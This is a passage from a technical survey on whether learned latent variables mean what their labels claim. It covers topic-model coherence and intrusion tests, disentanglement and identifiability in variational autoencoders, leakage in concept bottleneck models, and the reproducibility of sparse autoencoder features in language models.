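| Leading words | NPMI | Rating (1–3) | Found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| condolences, mourns, mourn, heartfelt | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, new_york | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

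The first topic comes from company earnings reports. NPMI gives it a high score because its abbreviations very often appear side by side, and D-VAE produced many topics of this kind. Judges were familiar with the words in about 70% of D-VAE's topics, compared with over 90% for the other two models. When Hoyle and colleagues excluded answers from people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's human scores improved, but the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

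The same table gives reason to doubt the human tests. Most people found the intruder among the financial abbreviations even though they thought the words had little to do with each other, perhaps because an ordinary word stands out among abbreviations. Judges did little better than chance at finding the intruder in the topics about condolences and bedrooms, although newspaper readers would recognise these topics as coming from obituaries and property listings.

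Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, repeated the comparison with specialists. They fitted six models to 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science and collected nearly 4,000 answers from ten philosophy students. Top2Vec, which represents words and documents as points in a space and looks for clusters, had the highest automatic coherence of the six and the lowest accuracy at word intrusion, 69%. BERTopic, another clustering method, had the second-lowest coherence and the highest accuracy, 90%. These students knew the vocabulary, so unfamiliar words can't be the main explanation. (The automatic score here was a relative of NPMI called C_v, and the uncertainty about each model was large.)

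Prouteau and colleagues also introduced a task in which people see eight words and decide whether they come from one topic or a mixture of two. Top2Vec did best, so its topics were apparently easy to tell apart, even though individual words in them often looked out of place. A model's rank therefore depends on whether the task tests how well the words within a topic fit together or how easily people can distinguish one topic from another.

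### Language models as judges

Some researchers now give the judges' tasks to language models. *S2WTM* (2025), for example, introduces a topic model and uses GPT-4 to rate its topics and look for intruders. *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) adds questions about whether a topic's words suit a document and which of the document's themes they miss. It also tests whether the language model responds to meaning by inserting an unrelated word, such as "Shakespeare", into a topic and asking the model to find it.

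These judgements give mixed evidence on whether NPMI works. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) compares NPMI with a language model's coherence ratings on three collections of documents. The correlation was 0.55 on one and 0.23 on another, but −0.34 on a collection of legal texts, where topics with higher NPMI scores tended to get worse ratings. The language model's results on its two tasks, rating and intrusion, correlated better with each other, at between 0.51 and 0.68.

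People may disagree about what a topic means even when a language model rates it highly. In *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025), GPT-3.5 gave a topic about parsing 2.8 or 3 out of 3, depending on the prompt, but users agreed relatively poorly on how to interpret it. Language models learn from text which words belong together, so their ratings of word lists may be a more sophisticated form of the coherence score.

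Newer tests also use the documents. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) uses a language model to judge which of two topic models better describes a given document, then converts the judgments into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. *ProxAnn* more closely follows how a researcher uses topics. A judge reads seven documents and 15 keywords from one topic, names the topic, and then rates from 1 to 5 how well each of seven other documents fits that name. If the topic is good, the documents rated highest should also be those to which the model assigned the largest share of the topic.

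Hoyle and colleagues applied this test to LDA and two newer models, using Wikipedia articles and summaries of bills from the US Congress. LDA, by then more than 20 years old, did at least as well as the newer models. For several of BERTopic's topics, people thought the documents that the model ranked lower fitted best. NPMI barely correlated with the results, with coefficients between −0.18 and 0.01.

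When language models did the same task, the best were about as reliable as one randomly chosen person. They are therefore useful to developers who can't afford human judges, and researchers use them in a similar way to label features inside neural networks. But disagreement between people is one of the clearest signs of a poor topic, and developers can't see it if they use a model in place of one person. For a topic from the bills with the keywords "act, consumer, credit, employee, card", the names included "Individual Protection Laws" and "Labor Laws and Protections". These sound alike, but a bill against credit card fraud would fit only the first.

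### Topics named in advance

An analyst can avoid some of this guesswork by choosing the names first. Eshima, Imai and Sasaki (2020), in *Keyword Assisted Topic Models*, let researchers attach a few keywords to each topic before fitting, which turns a discovered variable into something closer to a specified one. When the model draws a word from such a topic, it uses the keywords alone with probability π and the whole vocabulary otherwise:

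p(w | topic) = (1 − π) φ(w) + π φ̃(w)

where φ̃ is a distribution over the keywords. If π is 0.3, and "employee" has probability 0.01 in the ordinary distribution and 0.2 among the keywords, its overall probability is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.067. The method estimates π from the documents, so keywords that suit them badly lose influence.

Eshima and colleagues tested the method on 4,421 congressional bills that human coders had already sorted into 21 policy areas. They took about 20 keywords per topic from the coders' handbook and compared the results with those of an otherwise identical version of LDA without keywords. LDA's topics have no names, so they gave them whichever names made LDA classify the bills best.

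Even with this advantage, LDA had no recognisable topic for labour or foreign trade. Its topic labelled "labor" began "apply, tax, amendment, end, taxable", whereas the keyword model's version began "employee, benefit, individual, rate, compensation". LDA's "foreign trade" topic began "air, vessel, airport", and it had another topic about transport. LDA also mixed crime with immigration. The keyword model kept them apart, although only 52 bills were mainly about immigration.

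The keyword model produces better word lists partly because it favours the keywords from the start, so classification is a fairer test. Eshima and colleagues measured how well each topic's share of a bill separated the bills that coders had assigned to that policy area from the rest. The keyword model did better in five of the six areas they present in detail, and much better in labour, transport, foreign trade, and law and crime.

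The exception was government operations, the largest area with 864 bills, which neither model found. The handbook's keywords for it, such as "administrative" and "capital", rarely appear in its bills. Naming and defining a variable beforehand did not ensure that it would match its name and definition. In a later comparison, *Keyword Assisted Embedded Topic Model* (Harandizadeh, Priniski and Morstatter, 2021) used both automatic scores and people's answers to a topic-intrusion task, and found that its keyword model produced better topics than other guided models.

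Keywords also make the results more stable. The fitting procedure starts from a random point and may find different topics each time. Eshima and colleagues ran each model from five starting points, and LDA's classification performance varied more between runs than the keyword model's, again except for government operations. Relabelling is harmless here too, but a topic from one run may have no counterpart in another. An analyst who publishes one run has shown one way to divide up the documents, but a different random start might have led to different names.

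The number of topics can also affect a model's results. The political scientist Catalinac found that after Japan changed its electoral system in 1994, Liberal Democratic Party candidates wrote relatively more about broad policies, such as pensions and defence, and less about local spending. Eshima and colleagues reanalysed her 7,497 manifestos with 16 keyword topics and 0, 5, 10 or 15 additional topics without keywords. With five additional topics, the estimated share of broad policy rose from about 71% in 1993 to 90% in 1996, and the result was similar with 10 or 15. The result differed with no additional topics, presumably because the 16 keyword topics did not cover everything in the manifestos. The estimates from a standard model without keywords changed substantially with the number of topics.

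The 95% interval for the 1993 figure ran only from 70.1% to 72.3%. Such an interval assumes that the number and meaning of the topics are right, so it does not account for what may be the largest source of error.

### What agreement between judges shows

Judges in a word-intrusion test don't see any documents. The list "dog, horse, pig, cow, cat" would score close to 100% even if the documents with the largest share of that topic were about banking. A high score therefore shows that the words belong together in English, but not that the topic's proportions measure how much a document is about animals, which is what a researcher usually wants to know.

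Testing with documents reduces this gap. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people saw summaries of five conversations that a method called TopicGPT had assigned to one topic, and a sixth from a different topic. They picked out the sixth 93% to 98% of the time. This is good evidence that the topics separate conversations in ways people can recognise, but participants did not have to say what the five had in common, and they might have disagreed about it.

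For *ProxAnn*, Hoyle and colleagues asked people to name topics and rate how well documents fit them. People generally agreed with each other more than with the model. Sometimes they wrote similar names and gave the documents similar ratings, while the model's proportions followed another pattern. LDA may assign a document entirely to one topic because no other topic fits it better. In such cases the judges have found a meaningful category that differs from the latent variable, and researchers who used the judges' name for the model's proportions would be reporting on a category that nobody had measured.

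Topics are easier to test by experiment than personality factors or general intelligence, because an experimenter can easily change what a document is about. A journalist who agrees to write about tennis will use words like "racket" and "serve" as a result. An experimenter could ask several journalists for articles on tennis and on law, and check whether the proportions of topics 1 and 2 changed accordingly. If the proportion of topic 2 rose as much in articles about disputed line calls as in articles about trials, "law" would be the wrong name for it, even if many judges had chosen that name.

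## Factors learned by generative neural networks

A topic model predicts a document's words by adding up topics, and factor analysis predicts a person's ratings by adding up factors, but addition works badly for pictures. As a dark ball rolls across a white background, a pixel in its path turns from white to dark and back to white, so the pixel's brightness is not a multiple of the ball's position. Engineers therefore replace the sum with a neural network, which can learn almost any relationship between latent variables and pixels. Many researchers hoped that the latent variables would be things people notice in a picture, such as an object's position, size and colour.

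### The variational autoencoder

Diederik Kingma and Max Welling's variational autoencoder consists of two networks. The decoder turns the latent variable z, which might be a list of ten numbers, into a picture. The encoder takes a picture x and outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each coordinate of z, which together define an approximation to the posterior p(z | x). Under the prior p(z), the coordinates are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution.

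Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, write this kind of model as

x = f(z) + noise

where f is the decoder. Factor analysis is the special case in which f only multiplies z by a table of loadings.

Fitting the model in the usual way would mean integrating over every possible z, which is impractical when f is a network. Engineers instead maximise

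average of log p(x | z) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where q is the encoder's distribution and the average is over values of z drawn from it. The first term is high if the decoder can rebuild the picture from z. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from the prior. The whole expression never exceeds log p(x), so raising it raises a lower limit on how well the model fits.

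For a single coordinate the penalty is

½ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

A coordinate with m = 0 and s = 1 for every picture adds no penalty but carries no information. One with m = 2 and s = 0.1 adds a penalty of 3.8, which is worthwhile only if the coordinate raises the log probability of the picture by more than 3.8. Training therefore favours short, useful descriptions, but the objective has no term for size or colour.

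### The hope of disentanglement

Researchers call a representation disentangled if each coordinate tracks one factor of the world. Moran and Aragam's definition requires one learned coordinate for each true factor, in any order, and each coordinate must be an invertible function of its factor. A coordinate that measured a square's area instead of its width would still count, but one that mixed width with colour would not.

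Several methods change the penalty to encourage this. The β-VAE multiplies it by a number β greater than 1, which pushes the encoder's output closer to the independent prior. FactorVAE adds a separate penalty for statistical dependence between coordinates. Both methods assume that if the true factors are independent, a network with independent coordinates will tend to find them.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence can't guarantee this. The simplest case is the familiar rotation of normal factors, which doesn't change their distribution. Suppose that pictures of a disc vary in size, z₁, and brightness, z₂, which are independent and standard normal. Define

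z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

z₂′ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

A decoder that converts the new coordinates back to size and brightness before drawing the disc produces every picture with the same probability as before. But changing z₁′ alone now changes both size and brightness.

In a linear model, factors that aren't normal can reveal their axes. With a flexible decoder this escape is closed, because the decoder can undo a curved change of coordinates as easily as a rotation. Locatello and colleagues construct one in four steps:

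1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which spreads it evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the corresponding value of a standard normal variable.
3. Rotate the result so that every new coordinate depends on every old one.
4. Reverse the second step and then the first.

Suppose size and brightness are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A disc with size 0.84 and brightness 0.50 has normal values of 1 and 0. The rotation above turns these into 0.71 and −0.71, which correspond to percentiles of 0.76 and 0.24. A disc with size 0.50 and brightness 0.50 stays at 0.50 and 0.50. The two discs differ only in size, but they differ in both new coordinates. Over all discs, the new coordinates are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, like the old ones.

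Infinitely many rotations are suitable, so infinitely many such models have the same p(x). No method can use pictures alone to identify the model that produced them, and a representation that is disentangled for one model is entangled for another. The proof applies to two or more independent factors that vary continuously.

Mathematicians had known for decades that independence was too weak to determine a unique set of components. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952. Applied to people's heights and weights, it could use height as the first component and each person's weight percentile among people of the same height as the second. The second component is independent of the first because at every height the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Starting with weight, or with some mixture of the two, would also yield a pair of independent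 components, so independence gives no reason to prefer one pair over another.

The theorem does not settle whether networks find the right factors in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem covers arbitrary data and ignores any structure real data may have. Training might naturally settle on size and brightness instead of a curved mixture of them. Experiments are needed to show whether it does so reliably.

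### Twelve thousand networks

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models using six methods, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points, on seven sets of pictures. The pictures included cars, toys and simple shapes, and one set showed the shapes against patches of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. As in Armstrong's test with blocks of metal, the researchers knew the true factors, so they could check whether each method recovered them.

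They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement. One of these, the mutual information gap, measures how much more the most informative coordinate reveals about a factor than the second most informative one does. The gap for size, for example, is 1 if one coordinate reveals everything about size and the others reveal nothing, and 0 if the top two reveal equal amounts. Five of the six measures tended to agree, though how closely depended on the pictures.

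The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and strength of penalty together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. A model with a poor setting often outscored one with a good setting because it had a luckier start. The methods also only partly achieved the independence they aimed for. Values drawn from the encoder's distribution were mostly uncorrelated, but the means, which researchers usually take as the representation, were often correlated.

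Someone with unlabelled pictures could not reliably recognise a lucky training run from the quality of the rebuilt pictures or the size of the penalty. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the best setting on pictures with known factors and using it elsewhere. On the same pictures and the same measure, but with a new random start, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 81% of the time. The figure fell to 55% when they picked the second set of pictures and the second measure at random. Models with higher scores also did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer labelled examples.

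These results are limited to simple pictures and one network architecture. The researchers also fixed the settings in advance, so other settings might have done better. The problem of selecting a network is harder to dismiss, because the scores require the true factors, and an analyst who already has those doesn't need a network to discover them.

Later work helps to explain why the methods sometimes succeed. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Rolinek and co-authors that the standard methods work only when the encoder treats the coordinates of each picture's z as uncorrelated. The purpose of that restriction is to make an approximate posterior easier to compute. If the restriction selects the axes, a well-disentangled network succeeds partly because of a crude approximation, and there is no general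 reason for the approximation to favour factors that people recognise.

### What restores identifiability

Much of the theoretical work since 2019 has been about what a researcher must add to make the factors identifiable. These additions are extra data or restrictions on the model, and each one brings in some knowledge of the subject.

**Time and labels.** Hyvärinen and colleagues consider a recording that falls into known segments, such as a brain recording in which some sources are more active at certain times. The decoder is invertible and stays the same throughout, while the distributions of the factors change. In segment t, the log probability density of an observation is

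log pₜ(x) = Σ [bᵢ(zᵢ) + λᵢ(t) qᵢ(zᵢ)] + log |det J(x)|

where bᵢ and qᵢ are fixed functions, λᵢ(t) describes how factor i is distributed in that segment, and the last term measures how far the decoder stretches or squeezes space near x. Subtracting the same equation for segment 0 removes everything that doesn't change:

log pₜ(x) − log p₀(x) = Σ [λᵢ(t) − λᵢ(0)] qᵢ(zᵢ)

The left side depends only on the distribution of the data, so any other model that fits equally well must give the same right side. If there are more segments than factors, and the factors change in sufficiently different ways, the other model's functions of its own factors can only be linear mixtures of the qᵢ(zᵢ). Methods for linear models with non-normal components can then separate these mixtures.

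The analyst recovers qᵢ(zᵢ), a function of the factor zᵢ that may contain less information than zᵢ itself. If zᵢ is normally distributed with mean zero and only its variance changes, qᵢ(zᵢ) is zᵢ². If zᵢ were an object's position, the analyst would learn how far the object is from the centre but not on which side.

The same argument works if t is a label, such as the patient or country that an observation came from. It then assumes that the label changes each factor separately and does not change the decoder. In an international survey, for example, a researcher would have to assume that an attitude produces the same answers in every country, and translation could easily make that false.

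**Interventions.** Experimenters can collect data after changing one factor. Moran and Aragam describe experiments in which biologists activate one gene at a time and record the activity of many genes in each cell. A latent variable in a model of this data might represent a biological process involving a group of genes. Buchholz and colleagues proved that such data can identify normally distributed latent variables behind a nonlinear decoder, and the causal links between them, if each variable has an intervention that acts on it alone and cuts it off from its usual causes. Squires and colleagues showed that even with a linear decoder, no method can in general recover the causal links without at least one intervention on every latent variable.

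Biologists know which gene they activated, but not which latent variable this changed, or whether it changed only one. The assumption that each intervention changes a single latent variable is therefore a claim about how the cell works, and it could be wrong. With pictures, researchers can rotate or recolour a photograph and assume that what it depicts stays the same, but this gives weaker help in identifying the latent variables.

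Some results rely on a sparsity assumption, which is that each factor has at least two observables that depend on it and on no other factor. Moran and co-authors used such observables, called "anchor features", in a version of the variational autoencoder that learns which observables each factor affects. The assumption resembles Thurstone's simple structure. It suits genes better than pixels, because a biologist may have reason to think that certain genes take part in only one process, whereas an object that moves around can affect any pixel.

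**Structure in the decoder or the prior.** Kivva and colleagues proved that a piecewise linear decoder is enough to identify the latent variables, up to an affine transformation, if it never gives two values of z the same output and the latent variables form distinct normal clusters. Researchers who rely on this result have to assume that the clusters exist. Gresele and colleagues assume that small changes in different factors change the observables in perpendicular directions, which rules out some false solutions. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that also requiring the decoder to preserve lengths is too restrictive, because the decoder can then only rotate, reflect and shift the latent space and is no longer nonlinear.

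Such theorems usually assume unlimited data and a correct model. Moran and Aragam say that researchers have done little research on what happens when the model is misspecified, which matters because the added assumptions now determine what the factors mean.

### Distances instead of coordinates

Syrota and colleagues take another approach that needs no labels. They argue that scientists studying a plot of latent variables rarely care about the coordinates and mostly want to know which points are close together. Ordinary distances in such a plot are unreliable. When the researchers trained two models on the same gene activity data, both found similar clusters of cells, but the distances between the clusters differed considerably.

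Their solution is to measure distance along the decoder's output. To compare two latent points, draw a path γ between them, decode every point on the path, and add up how much the output changes:

length = ∫ |d f(γ(t)) / dt| dt

The distance is the length of the shortest such path. Suppose the data lie on a half circle of radius 1, and one model gives the angle as πz while another gives it as πz². In both, z lies between 0 and 1, and the priors are chosen so that the two models assign the data the same probability. The points at 0° and 90° are 0.50 apart in the first model's latent space and 0.71 apart in the second's, but the distance along the half circle is π/2, or about 1.57, in both models.

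The proof requires that the decoder never gives two latent points the same output, which ordinary variational autoencoders don't guarantee. Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different starting points on handwritten digits, using a decoder that meets this requirement, and compared the distances between the same 100 pairs of pictures. They did the same for photographs of faces with an ordinary decoder. In both cases the new distances varied less between models than straight-line distances did. Oddly, their significance test uses this result as the null hypothesis, and they treat a p-value of 1.00 as strong support for it. But the test statistics of −8.6 and −22.3 do clearly support their claim.

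A reliable distance still depends on how the researcher measures differences between observations. If the measure compares pixels, two photographs of one person in different light may be further apart than photographs of two people in the same light. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measure affects the result, but argue that most data come with units that make the choice easier. Their method can support the claim that two cells are alike, but it does not provide an axis that could be labeled size or age.

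### Concepts from comparisons

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, try to recover separate variables by comparing labeled classes that have different concepts. They don't assume a particular form for the decoder or the distributions. In their illustration, sharks and turtles both live in the ocean, but sharks are predators with sleek bodies and turtles have shells. Comparing the two can separate "predator" and "sleek body" from the concepts that turtles have, but not from each other. A third class, such as crocodiles, could help separate those two if its members were predators without sleek bodies.

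To recover every concept that depends on class, the method needs, for each concept, a group of classes in which exactly one class has that concept and the others together have all the remaining concepts. Zheng and colleagues give the example of dog breeds that all bark and have fur, so comparing the breeds cannot separate barking from furriness.

Working "without parametric assumptions" still requires other assumptions. People have to supply the classes, and the concepts must be independent within each class. Zheng and colleagues say that wings and feathers, though related, become independent once we know that the animal is a bird. Independence is less plausible for size and leg length, since larger members of a species tend to have longer legs.

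The researchers varied one learned variable at a time on pictures of clothing and looked at what changed. They named three variables for pullovers "sleeve length", "torso length" and "shoulder width", much as people name a topic in a topic model from its top words. The names look reasonable, but the pictures had no labels for the true concepts to check them against, and the paper highlights the variables that varied most.

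### Identifiable but not understandable

Moran and Aragam warn that an identifiable variable may still mean nothing to anyone. Principal components, for instance, are usually well defined but often have no clear interpretation, as in the Tom Swift example with blocks of metal.

Whether people can interpret a factor is a separate question from whether the factor matches a meaningful concept. Researchers can make progress on the first question by looking at which observables the factor affects. If it affects a group of genes that biologists already associate with cell division, researchers may be able to interpret the factor in the same way. The second question has no formal answer, because what counts as meaningful depends on the context. "Size" might refer to the dimensions of an object, the storage that a file needs or the number of people in a town, and a theorem about the data distribution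 p(x) can't establish which meaning is intended.

A factor can also be identifiable and easy to explain but irrelevant to the question being studied. Biologists often process cells in batches, and small differences in handling can affect every measurement in a batch. A network might correctly recover the batch as a latent variable. If a disease happened to be more common in one batch, a biologist might wrongly name the variable after the disease, and the label would still be wrong even if the factor was stable across training runs.

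Researchers usually need labels for the concepts people care about before they can connect factors with them. This raises the question of why the network should discover its own variables at all.

### Variables that people choose

In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, people choose the intermediate variables. An encoder g predicts a list of concepts from the input, and a classifier h predicts the final label from the concepts alone:

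ĉ = g(x), ŷ = h(ĉ)

A model that identifies birds might first estimate whether the bird has a yellow beak and a forked tail, then use those estimates to predict the species. People label each training picture with its concepts as well as its species, so the meaning of "yellow beak" is set in advance, as it was for infection with campylobacter.

The number that the encoder produces may nevertheless mean something else. Suppose that two equally common species both have yellow beaks, and the encoder gives "yellow beak" a value of 0.9 for every bird of species A and 0.8 for every bird of species B. Both values round to "yes", so the encoder is right about every beak. But a classifier that predicts A above 0.85 and B below it will also identify every bird, using a concept that doesn't distinguish the two species. Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept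 Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines its amount as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where c is the true concept and H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. Knowing only that the beak is yellow leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species, and knowing the encoder's value leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example where the value for "young" contains the name of a basketball team, and this helps the model predict that a person is male. Leakage doesn't necessarily lower accuracy, so it is easy to miss. One test is to give the classifier only concepts known to be irrelevant to the label. If it still predicts the label well, the values must contain something besides the concepts.

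The risk depends partly on how the networks are trained. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three procedures from Koh and colleagues: training both networks together, training the encoder first and then the classifier on its output, or training the classifier separately on human-supplied concept labels. Joint training rewards the encoder for any code that improves the final prediction. With separate training, the classifier receives the same label, "yes", for the beaks of both species, so it can't learn to use the difference between 0.8 and 0.9. Forcing every value to be 0 or 1 also helps, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that some leakage remains. For instance, an encoder could pass on information through which birds' beaks it labels incorrectly.

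Leakage matters when someone relies on the concept's name. The same paper notes that a leaky value can no longer be read as the probability that the concept is present. Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If an ornithologist sees that a bird of species B definitely has a yellow beak and raises the yellow-beak value from 0.8 to 1, the classifier will switch from the right species to the wrong one.

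## Features found inside language models

A concept bottleneck model works only if people can list the relevant concepts in advance. Nobody can do that for a language model, which learns from text on almost every subject, so researchers look for latent variables in the network after training. For each token of text (a word or part of a word), every layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. The latent variables, called features, are the concepts that researchers think combinations of these numbers represent. The numbers themselves are not latent, because a program can record them all.

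### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

The simplest approach is to interpret each number, or neuron, separately, but this is difficult because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) write in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that researchers first hoped this approach would work.

A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It says that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and if only a few concepts are present at once. Suppose that a layer has just two neurons and represents three concepts with these directions:

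tennis = (1, 0)

law = (0, 1)

cooking = (0.6, 0.8)

The first neuron responds to both match reports and recipes. Rotating the axes, as psychologists do with personality factors, would not separate all the topics, because two axes can't line up with three directions.

### Rebuilding activations from a few directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature values z, and its decoder uses z to rebuild the activation:

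z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + Σ zⱼ dⱼ

Training determines W, b, c and the directions dⱼ, each of length 1. The function σ replaces negative values with zero, and in some designs small positive values as well. The dictionary contains many more directions than there are neurons. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 directions for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304 numbers in each activation.

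Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes using many features at once, and a larger λ increases the penalty. A design called TopK keeps a fixed number of features for each token, such as 64, instead of using a penalty.

The decoder has the same form as factor analysis, with the directions as loadings. Because there are more directions than neurons, many combinations of features produce the same activation, and the penalty determines which one training favours. In the example with two neurons, the activation (3, 4) could be 3 units of tennis plus 4 of law, or 5 units of cooking. Both rebuild it exactly, but the first has a penalty of 7λ and the second 5λ, so training favours cooking. If the text was about a lawsuit between tennis players, cooking is the wrong interpretation. Such coincidences are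 rarer with thousands of neurons and few active concepts, which is why the method might work.

Sparsity does not guarantee that features can be separated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. This limit is related to the impossibility results for generative networks, and in both cases stronger assumptions can help. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions, including sparse links between concepts, under which the learned variables in an image generator match the true ones.

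### How a feature gets its label

Early studies found features for DNA sequences and legal terms in small language models, and by 2024 researchers had applied dictionary learning to much larger ones, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The method produces too many features for people to name by hand, so language models name most of them.

A program first runs a large collection of text through the network and finds the passages where a feature is most active. A language model reads these passages and writes a description, such as "adverbs of frequency". The researchers then test the description on other passages. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three tests:

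- **Simulation.** A language model uses the description to predict how active the feature is on each token. The score depends on the correlation between the predicted and actual values.
- **Detection.** A language model picks out the passages that contain a token that activates the feature.
- **Fuzzing.** A language model sees passages with some tokens marked, and decides in which passages the marked tokens really activate the feature.

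Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran the detection test on two dictionaries of 32,768 features from Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used 100 passages that activated each feature and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would score about 0.5. A quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues report an average of 0.90 for Gemma-2-2B, though with a different autoencoder.

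These tests are more demanding than word intrusion, the standard test for topics, because they check a label against text, not just a list of words. A label with a high score is at least partly correct about when the feature is active, but the language model may still not use the concept.

### Features of a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested this by labelling features from networks that had learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies had the weights the models start with before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they also ran a trained network with each occurrence of a token replaced by fresh random noise.

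The researchers labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores from trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in smaller models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores distinguished trained from random single-layer networks.

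The labels for features in random networks may well have been correct. A rare word such as "serendipitous" enters a random network as the same list of numbers every time, so the activations it produces have something in common. A feature can respond to that word alone, and a label that names the word will predict the feature's activity very well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, but not in random ones, the features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

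So a high average score does not show that the network has learned the concepts in the labels. Heap and colleagues criticize the test, but they do not claim that features from trained networks are meaningless. Their measure of spread suggests a better test, because a feature that responds to many different words for the same idea is harder to attribute to the input alone.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised the autoencoder instead. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values in one version, fixed the encoder's weights in another, and let each direction move only a little from its random starting point in a third. The labels for these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 after normal training. The restricted autoencoders also rebuilt activations nearly as well, explaining 79% of the variance compared with 85%.

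The directions in the third version were not completely random, since each could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.8. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) But researchers who compare dictionaries commonly treat two directions with a cosine of 0.7 as the same feature. By that standard, every direction remained the same feature as the random one it started as, and language models could still label them.

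### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from features they chose. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation combined about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

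When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, found only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the features.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. A researcher could not have told from the variance explained alone which autoencoder had found more of the features.

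TopK succeeded in the first version, so the task was possible. Whether the failures carry over to language models depends on how closely real activations resemble sums of independent random directions, which the superposition hypothesis leaves uncertain.

### Different random starts

When the true features are unknown, researchers can still check whether two autoencoders find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained two on the same activations from Pythia 160M, in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one to maximize overall similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

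Only 42% of the features were shared. This is far more than chance would produce. Activations here have 768 dimensions, so even the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given one. But more than half of the dictionary still depended on the starting weights. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, 30% of 131,000 features were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

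Many of the unshared features had poor labels, but some had good ones. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of letters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only that other autoencoder might never have found the country-name feature.

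Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend the method in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and found that a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others on average. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and dictionary and compared only the decoder's directions.

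A feature counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The proportions of stable and unstable features depended on the design of the autoencoder. The table compares three designs, each with about 60 features active per token.

| Design | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on feature values | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
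| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

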